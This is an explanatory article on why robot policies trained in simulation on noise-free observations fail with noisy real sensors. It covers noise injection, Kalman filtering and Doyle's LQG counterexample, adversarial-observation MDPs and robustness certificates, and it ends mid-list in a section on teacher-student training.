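# Robot policies trained on noise-free observations and deployed on noisy sensors: the sim-to-real gap and what robustness certificates do about it

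## What a policy observes in simulation and on the robot

Many robots now learn to walk, fly, drive or handle objects in simulation. A simulator computes how the robot and its surroundings move, and a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network over many simulated attempts until its commands accomplish the task. The simulator can supply the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to estimate those positions from cameras, lasers and other sensors, and the estimates are always somewhat wrong. A network that performs well in simulation may therefore fail on the robot. The two main remedies are to add errors to the observations during training and to allow for error in each decision while the robot runs. With either remedy, engineers can also try to prove how much error the system tolerates.

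*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) simulates a robot travelling at 1 metre per second towards a goal while a pedestrian crosses its path. At each step, a neural network trained on exact positions picks one of 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees either way. Given exact positions, it steers the robot around the pedestrian. If the pedestrian's reported position is half a metre to the left of the true one, the robot passes on the right, where the ground appears free, and hits the pedestrian. Collisions in the simulation rose steeply as the random position error increased towards half a metre.

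### States, observations and policies

The *state* is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings. The *observation* is the output of the sensors or of the software that interprets them. *Observation noise* is the difference between the observation and the true value, whatever its cause. A *policy*, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. A *clean-trained* policy is trained on noise-free observations, and a *noise-trained* policy is trained on observations with errors added.

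Most of the policies discussed below come from reinforcement learning, in which the designer scores behaviour with a *reward*. The pedestrian simulation pays 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor that usually lies just below 1. A *value function* gives the return to expect from a given state. One version, the Q-value, also fixes the first action:

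$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a\Big]$$

Because of the half-metre error, passing on the right has a high Q-value at the reported position but a low one at the true position, and the robot can compute only the first.

The policy and the robot form a *closed loop*, in which each action changes what the robot observes next. A robot that turns the wrong way has to choose its next action from a different position, perhaps in a situation that training hardly covered. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next.

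The usual mathematical model of such a task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a policy that receives the exact state needs no memory.

With noise, a reading that places the pedestrian at a certain spot fits many true positions, some of which require a left turn and others a right turn, so earlier observations become useful. For example, averaging 25 independent readings of a stationary object cuts a typical error from 50 cm to 10 cm. At ten readings a second, that takes two and a half seconds, in which a pedestrian walks about three metres, so the averaging has to include some model of how people move.

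A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this situation by adding a set of possible observations and a sensor model O(z | s), the probability of observing z in state s. The best policy then acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over states that the robot updates from its past observations and actions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of sim-to-real methods, that the POMDP reduces to an MDP when the sensors supply the full state without noise, as a simulator can. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) treat even the noise-free simulation as a POMDP in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the pedestrian study, because the robot does not observe the pedestrian's destination, which is part of the state.

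Few robots compute a belief explicitly. A common substitute is a network with memory. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent network for this reason. The network carries information from each step to the next as a robot hand caps a bottle or inserts a syringe plunger.

### The sim-to-real gap and its parts

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance or safety when a policy moves from the simulator to the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues define the "performance gap" as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality, and use "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments that cause the performance gap. The distinction is useful because a policy can transfer well from a crude simulator if it is insensitive to the simulator's errors.

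Expected return is a poor measure of safety, though. With the pedestrian rewards and no discounting, a policy that goes from always reaching the goal to colliding in one run out of ten loses only 0.125 of its average return. A *safety margin* has to be measured separately, as either the distance the system keeps from failure or the probability that it fails.

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes into four groups:

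- Dynamics: the simulator has the wrong friction, mass or contact behaviour.
- Perception: simulated sensors differ from real ones. Observation noise belongs here.
- Actuation: a simulated motor delivers its torque at once, and a real one lags.
- System design: real communication brings delays and lost messages, and control software may run at a different rate.

The categories in the list overlap, since a delay can act as observation noise. If an obstacle moves at 1.5 metres per second and its position reaches the policy a tenth of a second late, the observed position is off by 15 cm, and the error grows with the obstacle's speed.

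*NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) measured several of these parts separately by taking a navigation policy from a clean simulator and introducing one disturbance at a time among moving obstacles. Failures to detect an obstacle lowered the success rate by more than 5%. Zero-mean input noise, late observations, late actions and a changed control response each lowered it by about 1 to 3%. All of the disturbances together lowered it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% in the densest scenes. Of the single disturbances, input noise reduced smoothness the most, as measured by the rate of velocity changes. The ranking depends on the chosen size of each disturbance (the simulated detector missed 30% of the moving obstacles), and it comes from closed-loop simulation.

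One comparison on hardware comes close to isolating the part of the gap that comes from observations. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. A robot hand had to solve a Rubik's cube with 15 face rotations. It succeeded in 6 of 10 trials when sensors measured the angles of the cube's faces and in 2 of 10 when a vision system estimated them. Ten trials per condition are too few to rule out chance, but the drop is large and in the expected direction.

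### Kinds of observation noise

*Zero-mean noise* scatters readings around the true value, like the jitter in a camera's estimate of an object's position. Simulators often model it as Gaussian noise with a fixed spread. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real sensor noise often has a non-Gaussian distribution, changes with the state and the lighting, and produces successive errors that resemble each other. A depth camera's readings, for instance, become less certain with distance. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may overfit to simple Gaussian noise and fail on real noise.

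*Bias* is a constant error. A camera mounted slightly askew shifts every object the same way in every reading, so averaging the readings does not remove the shift. Pei and colleagues tested random noise and bias in simulation on a policy trained with 1 cm of random noise. Its performance score stayed above 60% with 3 cm of random noise. With a large enough constant offset, the syringe policy did worse than a policy with no vision.

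*Drift* is an error that builds up over time, so a short test may miss it. If a gyroscope reads a tenth of a degree per second too high, the robot's estimate of its heading is off by 6 degrees after a minute and by 60 after ten.

*Dropouts and reflections* are intermittent faults. Depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, satellite positioning signals bounce off buildings, and a laser beam may reflect off a polished surface and never return to the sensor. The laser fault matters later, in the trials on a real car. These errors are rare but large. If the software treats a missing return as open space out to a sensing limit of 4 metres, the reading for a wall 1 metre away is wrong by 3 metres.

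*Worst-case error* describes noise rather than a physical source of it. The engineer sets a limit and assumes that any error within it may occur, including the most harmful one. The allowed errors form the *perturbation set*, which often contains all errors up to a size ε. For the pedestrian robot, the engineer might allow an error of 20 cm in each coordinate of the pedestrian's position and none in the robot's own goal. To allow such differences, Everett and colleagues give each input its own ε.

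Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a bounded set cannot contain all of it. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the sensor's standard deviation, which covers about 95% of individual readings of a single quantity. If the sensor takes ten independent readings per second, the chance that all 100 readings in ten seconds stay within that limit is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

### Current training practice and noise injection

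Aljalbout and colleagues describe an iterative process for sim-to-real work. Engineers simulate the variables that matter and reduce mismatches with reality as far as they can. They choose training methods that tolerate the remaining mismatches, train on many simulated robots in parallel, and test on the real one. Then they correct the simulator and train again.

Current simulators leave much of the sensor model to the user. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a framework for simulating many robots at once on graphics processors, lists noise and drift as optional additions to a simulated motion sensor's readings. Users can also delay motor commands and run sensors at different rates. By design, the framework's fast distance sensor computes all its rays at a single instant, whereas a real rotating laser scanner records them one after another while the robot moves.

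Exact information from a simulator can be useful in training even if the robot will never have it. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns with this *privileged information*, and a student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from observations available on the real robot. Gao and colleagues note that the student cannot recover information that its observations do not determine.

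The most common way to prepare for the remaining mismatch is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's settings from run to run. *Noise injection* applies this to observations: the simulator adds random errors to what the policy receives, and the learning algorithm favours actions that still work. *SENSE-STEP* (2026), a study of a soft four-legged robot, adds noise to the force, orientation and rotation readings and randomly varies masses and joint stiffness. Xu and colleagues add their disturbances only after a first round of clean training. The extra training raised success under disturbance from 90.5% to 94.1% for a network that receives two seconds of history, but lowered it from 92.9% to 77.3% for one that receives only the current step. The disturbances included delays and control changes as well as noise, so these figures do not isolate the effect of noise injection, but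 they fit the POMDP account, in which a policy needs memory when its observations are noisy.

What does a policy learn from the noise? *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) gives a formula for policies that copy human demonstrations. The position of the robot's arm already hints at where the object is, because the demonstrator was steering towards it. Let V be the variance of the error in a guess from the arm alone, and s² the variance of the noise in the camera reading. The policy starts from the guess and moves a fraction

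$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

of the way towards the reading. If both errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm, it moves halfway. If the camera noise in training doubles to 4 cm, it moves only a fifth of the way. This is sensible against random noise, and it has a price: the policy also responds less to an object that really has moved. Constant bias remains a problem. Once the policy itself moves the arm, the arm's position shows only where the policy is heading, and until the hand touches something a constant offset looks exactly like a displaced object.

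### Test-time margins and certificates

A *test-time margin* leaves the trained network alone and changes how the robot uses it. For an observation o, the robot considers every state s within ε of o, finds the lowest Q-value of each action over those states, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{\|s-o\|\le\varepsilon} Q(s,a)$$

Lütjens and colleagues introduced this rule for the pedestrian task. The Q-values also reflect how the pedestrian is likely to move, so the rule differs from drawing a larger circle around the pedestrian. The engineer can change ε without retraining the policy, for example after fitting a worse sensor. If ε is too large, the robot becomes so cautious that it never reaches its goal.

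A *robustness certificate* is a statement, proved or backed by a statistical guarantee, that some property holds for every error in a perturbation set, or holds with a stated probability under a given noise distribution. Papers often use the word "safe" for three different kinds of claim. Some certificates concern a network's output, for instance that its chosen action stays the same for all errors below ε. Others concern a closed loop in simulation, for instance that a drone stays within its limits for ten seconds. A claim about the physical robot also requires trials or good evidence that the robot satisfies the certificate's assumptions.

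Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) certify a simulated closed loop in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They draw random starting states and disturbances, run the policy in the simulator and look for violations of the safety limits. They add any scenario that causes a violation to the training set and train again. If enough runs finish without a violation, they can bound its probability. For example, with a fixed number of 299 independent runs, if the probability of a violation in each run were above 1%, the probability of seeing none would be below 5%.

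The value of a certificate depends on which errors it covers, which property it guarantees, which model of the robot it applies to, how long it holds, and with what probability. The pedestrian certificate and the statistical one differ greatly on these points.

| Question | Everett and colleagues | Curcio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which errors? | Any observation error up to ε in each input | Disturbances from a chosen random process, which may include sensor noise |
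| Which property? | The chosen action's Q-value is within a computed amount of the best action's | The run breaks no safety limit and earns at least a stated reward |
| In which model? | The trained network, with no simulation of the motion | The simulator |
| For how long? | One decision | A fixed number of steps |
| With what probability? | Certain, if the error is within ε | Failure probability below a chosen level, with a chosen confidence |

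The pedestrian certificate would hold even for a badly trained network, whose Q-values may have little to do with collisions. The statistical certificate concerns collisions and falls, but its probability applies to the scenarios that Curcio and colleagues sampled. If those scenarios include only zero-mean noise and the real robot's camera is 3 cm out of place, the certified failure rate does not apply to that robot.

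## Why the best policy with perfect information can fail with noise

Acting on exact observations and acting on noisy ones are different optimisation problems. A learning algorithm can find the best policy for exact observations, and that policy can still perform poorly on a robot with noisy sensors, even if the simulated physics is perfectly accurate. A robot with a single coordinate illustrates this.

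### A one-dimensional robot

Let x be a robot's distance from the centre line of a corridor, positive on the right and negative on the left. The robot is unstable, so without correction its distance from the line grows by 20% per time step. The policy reads x with an error v and applies a correction proportional to the reading.

$$x' = a x + u, \qquad u = -K(x+v), \qquad a = 1.2$$

The number K is the policy's *gain*. Substituting the correction into the motion gives x′ = (a − K)x − Kv, so each step multiplies the old deviation by a − K and subtracts K times the sensor error. The loop is stable for gains between 0.2 and 2.2.

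With exact readings, the best gain is K = a = 1.2, which cancels the whole deviation in one step. Noise-free training that rewards small deviations will push the policy towards this gain.

Suppose now that the errors are random and independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The variance of x settles at the value S that one more step leaves unchanged, so S = (a − K)²S + K²σ², or

$$S = \frac{K^2\sigma^2}{1-(a-K)^2}$$

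At K = 1.2 the variance is 1.44σ², because each step removes the old deviation and replaces it with 1.2 times the latest sensor error. A smaller gain adds less noise but corrects old deviations more slowly. The variance is smallest at K = a − 1/a ≈ 0.37, where it is 0.44σ², less than a third of its value at K = 1.2.

The difference in safety is even larger. If there is a wall 2σ from the centre on either side and the noise is Gaussian, the robot is beyond a wall in about 10% of steps with K = 1.2 and about 0.3% with K ≈ 0.37. Over ten steps starting from the centre, the chance of at least one such failure is about 63% with the higher gain and below 3% with the lower one. Random noise in training would lead a learner to the lower gain, so noise injection works as intended in this example.

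The ranking reverses if the errors can take any value up to a limit ε. The worst deviation D then satisfies D = |a − K|D + Kε, which gives

$$D = \frac{K\varepsilon}{1-|a-K|}$$

The worst-case deviation is 1.2ε at K = 1.2 and 2.2ε at K ≈ 0.37. No gain makes it smaller than 1.2ε, so the policy that is best with perfect information is also best against worst-case errors. A constant bias does the most damage to the low gain, because it pushes the robot the same way at every step and the low gain corrects only weakly. Within five steps, the deviation exceeds the high gain's maximum of 1.2ε.

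A worst-case certificate and average-case training can therefore lead to opposite policies. If the walls are moved out to 3σ and the certificate covers all errors up to ε = 2σ, the size that Everett and colleagues suggest, the high-gain policy passes because its deviation never exceeds 2.4σ. The low-gain policy fails because its deviation can reach 4.4σ. Under Gaussian noise, however, the high-gain policy is beyond a wall in about 1.2% of steps, because Gaussian errors sometimes exceed 2σ, while the low-gain policy is beyond a wall in about six steps per million. If the sensor instead has a constant offset of 2σ, only the low-gain policy goes through a wall.

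Noise injection can account for bias if the training runs include some. When each run also has its own constant offset, drawn with the same standard deviation σ, the gain that minimizes the average squared deviation is about 0.85.

*The driver and the engineer*, by Bernat, Chen and colleagues, describes the same divide between two research traditions. Reinforcement learning maximises expected performance, while robust control theory concentrates on model uncertainty and worst cases. The paper argues that the two could complement each other.

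### What the separation principle promises

Using a gain of 0.37 is equivalent to applying the perfect-information policy to a better estimate of the position. The standard way to compute such an estimate is the *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next state from a model and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. The fraction it moves is V/(V + s²), which depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. The imitation study uses the same formula.

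In the corridor, the prediction before each reading is zero because the previous command aimed at the centre. The prediction's error has variance 0.44σ² and the reading's error has variance σ², so the filter moves its estimate 0.44/1.44 ≈ 0.306 of the way from zero to the reading. Multiplying by the perfect-information gain of 1.2 gives a gain on the reading of 1.2 × 0.306 ≈ 0.37. Older readings would not improve the estimate because the prediction already accounts for them.

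The general version of this setting is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) problem. The system is linear, Gaussian noise disturbs both its motion and its sensors, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. Venkataraman and Seiler, in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the optimal controller in two parts, a Kalman filter and a gain matrix that multiplies the filter's estimate:

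$$\hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + B u_t + L\,(y_t - C\hat x_t), \qquad u_t = -K\hat x_t$$

A describes the system's own motion, B the effect of commands, and C what the sensors measure; y is the observation and x̂ the state estimate. Under the *separation principle*, an engineer can design the gains K and L independently. K is the gain that would be optimal if the state were known, L is the best filter gain regardless of the control task, and together they form the best controller for the noisy problem. *Feedback Control Systems* (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2010) adds that this design always stabilises the system that the model describes.

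The principle does not justify feeding raw readings into a policy trained on noise-free observations, because it applies only when the policy receives the filter's estimate. It also depends on linearity. On a nonlinear robot, the best action may depend on how uncertain the estimate is. For example, the robot might need to drive to a spot with a better view before committing to a route. The principle also gives no guarantee for a robot that differs even slightly from the model.

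### The margins that an estimator removes

When the state of a linear system is known exactly and the cost is quadratic, the optimal controller is the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), which is guaranteed to tolerate large errors in the model. Its *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the real motors can be stronger or weaker than modelled before the loop becomes unstable. Its *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, state the guarantee, which goes back to Rudolf Kalman. The motors may be half as strong as modelled or stronger by any factor, and the phase margin is at least 60°. Sixty degrees is a sixth of a cycle, so if the phase margin applies at one cycle per second, the loop can absorb a delay of about 0.17 seconds.

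The web text *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives these numbers from a single inequality. Cut the loop at the motor, send in an oscillation of frequency ω, and let the complex number L(jω) describe how the loop changes its size and phase. The loop is on the edge of instability if L(jω) = −1 at some frequency, because the oscillation then sustains itself. For the regulator, Kalman showed that

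$$|1 + L(j\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

so L always stays at least a distance of 1 from the point −1. A motor m times as strong as the model's changes L to mL, and trouble begins where L = −1/m. For every m above one half, the point −1/m lies inside the forbidden circle, so L cannot reach it. The same circle gives the 60° by trigonometry.

The guarantee is for controllers that act continuously. Postlethwaite (2000) notes that a sampled controller's margins only approach the guaranteed values as the sampling rate increases. For example, the corridor robot acts in discrete steps, and with K = 1.2 it stays stable for motors between 0.17 and 1.83 times the expected strength.

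In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, asked whether any such guarantee survives when the regulator has to work from a Kalman filter's estimate. He proved by counterexample that none does. His system has two states, a sensor that measures only one of them, and a random disturbance w that pushes on both:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Let q be the penalty on deviations relative to commands, and W the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal regulator applies a gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) to each estimated state, and the optimal filter applies a gain d = 2 + √(4 + W) to each correction. If the real motor is m times as strong as the filter's model assumes, stability requires both

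$$1 + (1-m)\,fd > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f + d - 4 + 2(m-1)\,fd > 0$$

The left-hand condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(fd). Since f and d are both above 4, the loop can never tolerate a motor more than 6.25% too strong. At q = W = 1000, the limit is 0.09%. As q and W grow, the two conditions together narrow the permitted range towards m = 1.

In the formula, the loop's stability depends on a small difference between two large numbers, fd and m·fd. The filter subtracts the expected effect of its commands from its observations, and when the gains are high, this cancellation must be almost exact. A tiny error in the motor's strength leaves a remainder that the loop amplifies.

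For sim-to-real work, this means that the parts of the gap interact. A policy that handles observation noise optimally may do so by relying on the simulator's dynamics, and it may then fail because of an error in those dynamics that a cruder policy would tolerate. This does not always happen. For example, the corridor robot with its noise-optimal gain of 0.37 remains stable for motors between 0.55 and 6 times the expected strength. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design.

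### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's example

Venkataraman and Seiler asked whether a policy found by trial and error, with no explicit model or filter, has the same weakness. They converted Doyle's system to time steps of 0.1 seconds with q = W = 1000. The optimal controller tolerates motor strengths between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the nominal value, and phase errors of up to 0.07°.

They then searched for a policy with memory, with two internal states and four adjustable numbers, judging candidates by reward alone. They tried 100,000 random settings and kept the best. Its cost was 8% above the optimum, and its margins were almost as bad, at 0.9626 to 1.0059 in gain and 0.4° in phase. A motor 1% stronger than the simulated one would make the system unstable. To save computing time, they calculated each policy's expected reward exactly from the model, whereas a real learner would estimate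 it from simulated runs. This does not weaken the conclusion, because with enough data the learner's estimates would converge on the same rewards.

Training with noise does not solve the problem. The policies in this experiment already faced sensor noise, and increasing the random disturbance on the motion made the margins smaller. The disturbance does not depend on the policy's commands, whereas an error in the motor's strength multiplies them.

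As a remedy, Venkataraman and Seiler propose multiplying the motor command by a random factor 1 + δ in each training run, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b. They tried values of b up to 0.5 and repeated the search 100 times for each. Larger values of b gave wider margins but worse performance. In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, the policies were too simple to represent the optimal controller. Some were still fragile, and randomising the motor command widened their margins too. The evidence is numerical and comes from two small linear models, but it supports the common practice in robotics of randomising motor strength along with sensor noise.

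Doyle's system is still used to test learned controllers. *React to Surprises* (2025) trained neural networks to add corrections to a stable but deliberately mistuned controller for that system. Ordinary networks repeatedly became unstable during training, because the optimal policy lies close to the edge of the set of stable policies. The Youla-REN architecture avoided these failures because it can represent only controllers that stabilise the model. That guarantee covers only the model used for the design, so a Youla-REN that reached Doyle's optimum would still have Doyle's margins.

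### Observations chosen by an adversary

LQG theory describes noise by a probability distribution, so worst-case errors require a different decision process. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) defines a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds to an ordinary MDP a perturbation set B(s) for each state s, which contains every observation that may appear when the true state is s. An adversary ν picks an observation ν(s) from B(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the robot moves from its true state s.

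The adversary represents the worst-case error. Zhang and colleagues assume that its choice depends only on the current state. If the policy has no memory, this restriction does not weaken the adversary, because finding the worst adversary is then an ordinary MDP whose actions are the observations to show, and an ordinary MDP can be solved optimally without memory.

Finding the best policy is much harder. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy without memory is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues use an example with three states in a ring to prove that this need not hold when there is an adversary. In each state, the policy can stay or move on to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100. The adversary can show the policy any state in place of the true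 one.

| Policy | Worth without adversary, from states 1, 2 and 3 | Worth against the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin everywhere | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | about 34, 33, 33 | about 34, 33, 33 |

The policy that is optimal with perfect information loses all its reward, because the adversary can always show it a false state that leads it to choose the wrong action. The adversary can't reduce the coin toss's reward, because the coin toss ignores the observation. No deterministic policy earns at least 50 from all three states, so randomness can help.

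An optimal memoryless policy would have to match the best entry in every column. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay, whatever it observes, but then it earns 0 from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. So no optimal memoryless policy exists. This matters less to an engineer who knows where the robot starts, because policies can still be ranked by how much they earn from that state.

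Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss that an adversary can cause. Let D be the largest change that any permitted error makes in the policy's action probabilities, measured by the total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with nothing in common). Then

$$\text{loss} \le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The bound is the basis of a training method that penalises policies whose actions change with small observation errors, which belongs with the certificates for such policies. As a guarantee of performance it is weak. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802. The loss in the three-state example can never exceed 100, so the bound says nothing unless D is below about 0.5%.

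Worst-case errors can lower a policy's score far more than random errors of the same size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested a policy trained on exact observations on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. It scored 7,117 on average with exact observations and 5,486 with uniform random errors. When an adversary trained by reinforcement learning chose the errors, with the same limit on each one, the score fell to −660, meaning the runner went backwards. A worst-case certificate has to rule out such a result, but a sensor is unlikely to produce that sequence of errors by chance, so the low score is a poor forecast of performance on a robot.

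### What memory adds

In the corridor, a single reading was as useful as the whole history because the policy could fully cancel the expected deviation at every step and the sensor measured everything that mattered. Most robots lack at least one of these advantages.

Robots often have to infer velocity. Suppose a sensor measures an object's position ten times a second with an independent error of 1 cm. Estimating velocity from two successive readings gives a typical error of 14 cm per second. Fitting a straight line to ten readings reduces the error to 1.1 cm per second if the velocity is constant. A policy that receives only the latest reading cannot estimate velocity.

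A policy can even use past readings to detect a sensor's bias. If the corridor sensor has a constant offset and no random noise, two successive readings are enough to find the offset. Apart from the effect of the known command, the robot's true deviation grows by 20% between readings while the offset stays the same, so the deviation at the first reading is five times the unexplained change. Random noise makes this difficult because the factor of five multiplies the noise too. With an error of σ in each reading, the estimate is off by about 7σ, and the policy has to combine many steps to get a useful one.

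Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that once the adversary is fixed, its rule for choosing observations is a sensor model, so the policy faces a POMDP, where memory can help. Their example is a small grid with a goal and several traps, in which the adversary can shift the observed position by one cell. The adversary repeatedly makes the policy walk into a trap, even though the policy is an exact table of optimal actions with no neural network approximation error. A controller with eight internal states, computed for that same adversary, collects almost the full reward. This result shows the value of memory but doesn't guarantee robustness, because a new adversary designed against the controller might reduce its reward.

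Clean training does little to teach a network to use its memory, because the latest observation already contains most of the information it needs. On the simulated runner, a clean-trained recurrent network's score fell to −886 under attack, slightly worse than that of the network without memory. When Zhang and colleagues trained both types against adversaries, the recurrent network had the better worst-case score on all four simulated robots they tested.

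### A proof about transfer under partial observation

*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) proves how well a policy with memory can transfer when the designer does not know the robot's dynamics. The designer has a class of simulators, each an LQG system with its own matrices A, B and C. One matches the real system exactly, but the designer does not know which. The designer trains the policy on the whole class to minimise its largest shortfall from the best policy for each simulator. The paper defines the sim-to-real gap as the policy's expected total cost on the real system minus the lowest cost any policy could achieve there, which differs from the definition Aljalbout and colleagues use.

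For a task of H steps, they show that

$$\text{gap} \le \tilde O\big(\sqrt{\delta H}\big)$$

where δ measures the complexity of the simulator class and the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. A task four times as long can roughly double the total loss, so the loss per step halves. They also prove that no method can improve on the square root: for any policy, there is a class of simulators and a real system within it on which the gap grows at least in proportion to √H.

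The proof works because a policy with memory can learn during the task. Hu and colleagues construct an algorithm that begins with random commands to rule out unlikely systems. It then acts as if the real system were the most favourable one still consistent with the data, and refines this estimate as it goes. They bound the loss of this algorithm. The robustly trained policy minimises the worst loss over all policies with memory, so it must do about as well. A short history is enough because the influence of old observations fades exponentially in the systems the theorem covers.

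The theorem makes several restrictive assumptions. It assumes that the systems are linear, that the real system is in the simulator class, and that training finds the exact optimum. The real system must also be stable without control, which excludes the corridor robot, Doyle's example and any robot that has to balance. The most important assumption for observation noise is that every simulator includes sensor noise with the same distribution as the real sensor's. The sim-to-real gap in the theorem comes from unknown dynamics, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy trained without noise or with the wrong noise.

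### Limits set by the sensor

Some sensor arrangements make the task hard for every policy. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated cart that balances a 1-metre pole. The top part of the pole is hidden from the camera, and the policy receives only the position of the highest visible point. The lower this point is, the harder it is to tell the pole's tilt from the cart's movement.

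Control theory puts a number on the difficulty. Let T be the response of the watched point to errors in its measured position, and let ‖T‖ be the largest amplification at any frequency. For every controller that keeps the pole upright,

$$\|T\| \ge \left|\frac{pq-1}{p-q}\right|$$

The number p, the system's *unstable pole* in the mathematical sense, describes how fast the stick falls. Its *unstable zero*, q, depends on the height of the visible point. As the visible point moves down, q approaches p and the bound rises without limit. The theorem is for linear systems, but Xu and colleagues argue that it applies to all controllers here, including neural networks, because the cart and stick behave almost linearly when the stick is near upright.

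They trained a separate reinforcement-learning policy for each combination of height and sensor type. Each policy received the last 200 position estimates (four seconds of history) and was trained and tested with the same sensor. The table gives the success rate over 100 simulated ten-second runs. The amplification column is calculated by putting the simulation's masses, pole length and time step into the formula.

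| Height of visible point | Least possible amplification | Exact position | Depth camera | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera errors behind these failures were small. Position estimates were off by 0.03% of the full range (roughly half a millimetre) with the depth camera and 0.25% (roughly 4 millimetres) with the colour camera. As the visible point moves down, success falls faster with the colour camera, as one would expect from the theorem.

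The theorem does not explain the bottom row, where the policy failed even with exact positions, because it limits how well a controller can suppress sensor errors and exact readings have none. Xu and colleagues suspect that in the harder settings only nearly optimal policies earn a meaningful reward, so the learner gets little guidance before it finds one. The same problem may explain some of the decline in the other rows. A second family of controllers, computed with robust-control methods from a fitted linear model, deteriorated in the same pattern and usually did worse than reinforcement learning.

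These policies already had both remedies, memory and training with the right noise. With the colour camera, raising the visible point from 0.9 to 1.0 metres increased success from 1% to 58%. Switching to the depth camera and keeping the point at 0.9 metres increased success from 1% to 99%.

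## Experiments on training with noisy observations

### How noise injection works

Noise injection changes only the observations. At each step the simulator computes the true state s_t, draws an error v_t from a distribution D that the engineer has chosen, and passes their sum to the policy. The robot's motion and its reward still depend on the true state. Training searches for the network parameters θ that maximise

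$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid s_t+v_t),\qquad v_t\sim D$$

Training without noise is the special case in which every v_t is zero. With noise, many true states can produce the same observation, and training favours the action with the highest average reward across those states. In the corridor example, that action was a weaker correction.

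The engineer has to decide how often the simulated sensor errors change. Pei and colleagues redraw them at every control step, 15 times a second, with a standard deviation of 1 cm for the positions of the two parts and 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) for the finger joints. These errors partly cancel out over successive readings. If the simulator keeps the same error for a whole run, the error acts as a bias, and the policy has to find the true position from some other source, such as touch.

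One way to choose the size of the noise is to start from the real sensor's accuracy. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a policy for a small boat that collects floating bottles. The boat's navigation unit is accurate to 2 cm and half a degree, and they trained with errors of up to 3 cm and 1.4 degrees. Chang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame*, studied a robot arm that fits parts together. After they calibrated the camera against the arm, an error with a standard deviation of 2.5 mm remained, and they tested policies with errors of up to twice that.

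### Teacher-student training

Learning directly from noisy observations can be slow, because the same action in the same apparent situation succeeds in one run and fails in the next. Teacher-student training separates learning the task from learning to cope with the sensors. Chang and colleagues use it in four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher in simulation. The teacher receives the true state and also the error in the student's position reading.
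2. The teacher performs the task about 2,000 times. The simulator records each action together with the noisy observations that the student would have received.
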